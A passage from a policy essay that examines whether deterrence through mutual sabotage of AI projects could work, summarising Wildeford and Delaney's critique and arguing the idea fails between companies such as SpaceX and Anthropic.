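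Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that nuclear deterrence depends on conditions that AI lacks. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves gradually, so a state would struggle to say which step justified an attack. It might not see a hidden project or know who had sabotaged its own. An attack might fail because the victim could move its training elsewhere. And rivals might not believe a state's threat to bomb a data centre, since doing so would risk nuclear war. A defender of the paper replied in a comment on the article that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research would be a clear enough line. Such a project would probably take months, leaving rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

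The argument does not work for companies, whether or not it works for states. Hendrycks and colleagues start from an international system with no central authority, in which each state has to protect itself. SpaceX and Anthropic are subject to contracts, courts and a government. A company that feared a rival's project could take its evidence to officials, and if it hacked the rival's data centre instead, its executives could go to prison.

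The threat would not be mutual either. SpaceX can switch off perhaps a quarter to a third of Anthropic's compute, while Anthropic can do little in return beyond withdrawing Claude from SpaceX's coding tool. SpaceX could also profit from the sabotage by selling Grok to Claude's customers, so Anthropic could not expect to avoid an attack just by behaving responsibly. And deterrence through sabotage works only while each side stays vulnerable. A state can't easily move its AI industry out of a rival's reach, but Anthropic can rent compute from other suppliers, and would have good reason to if SpaceX openly threatened it.
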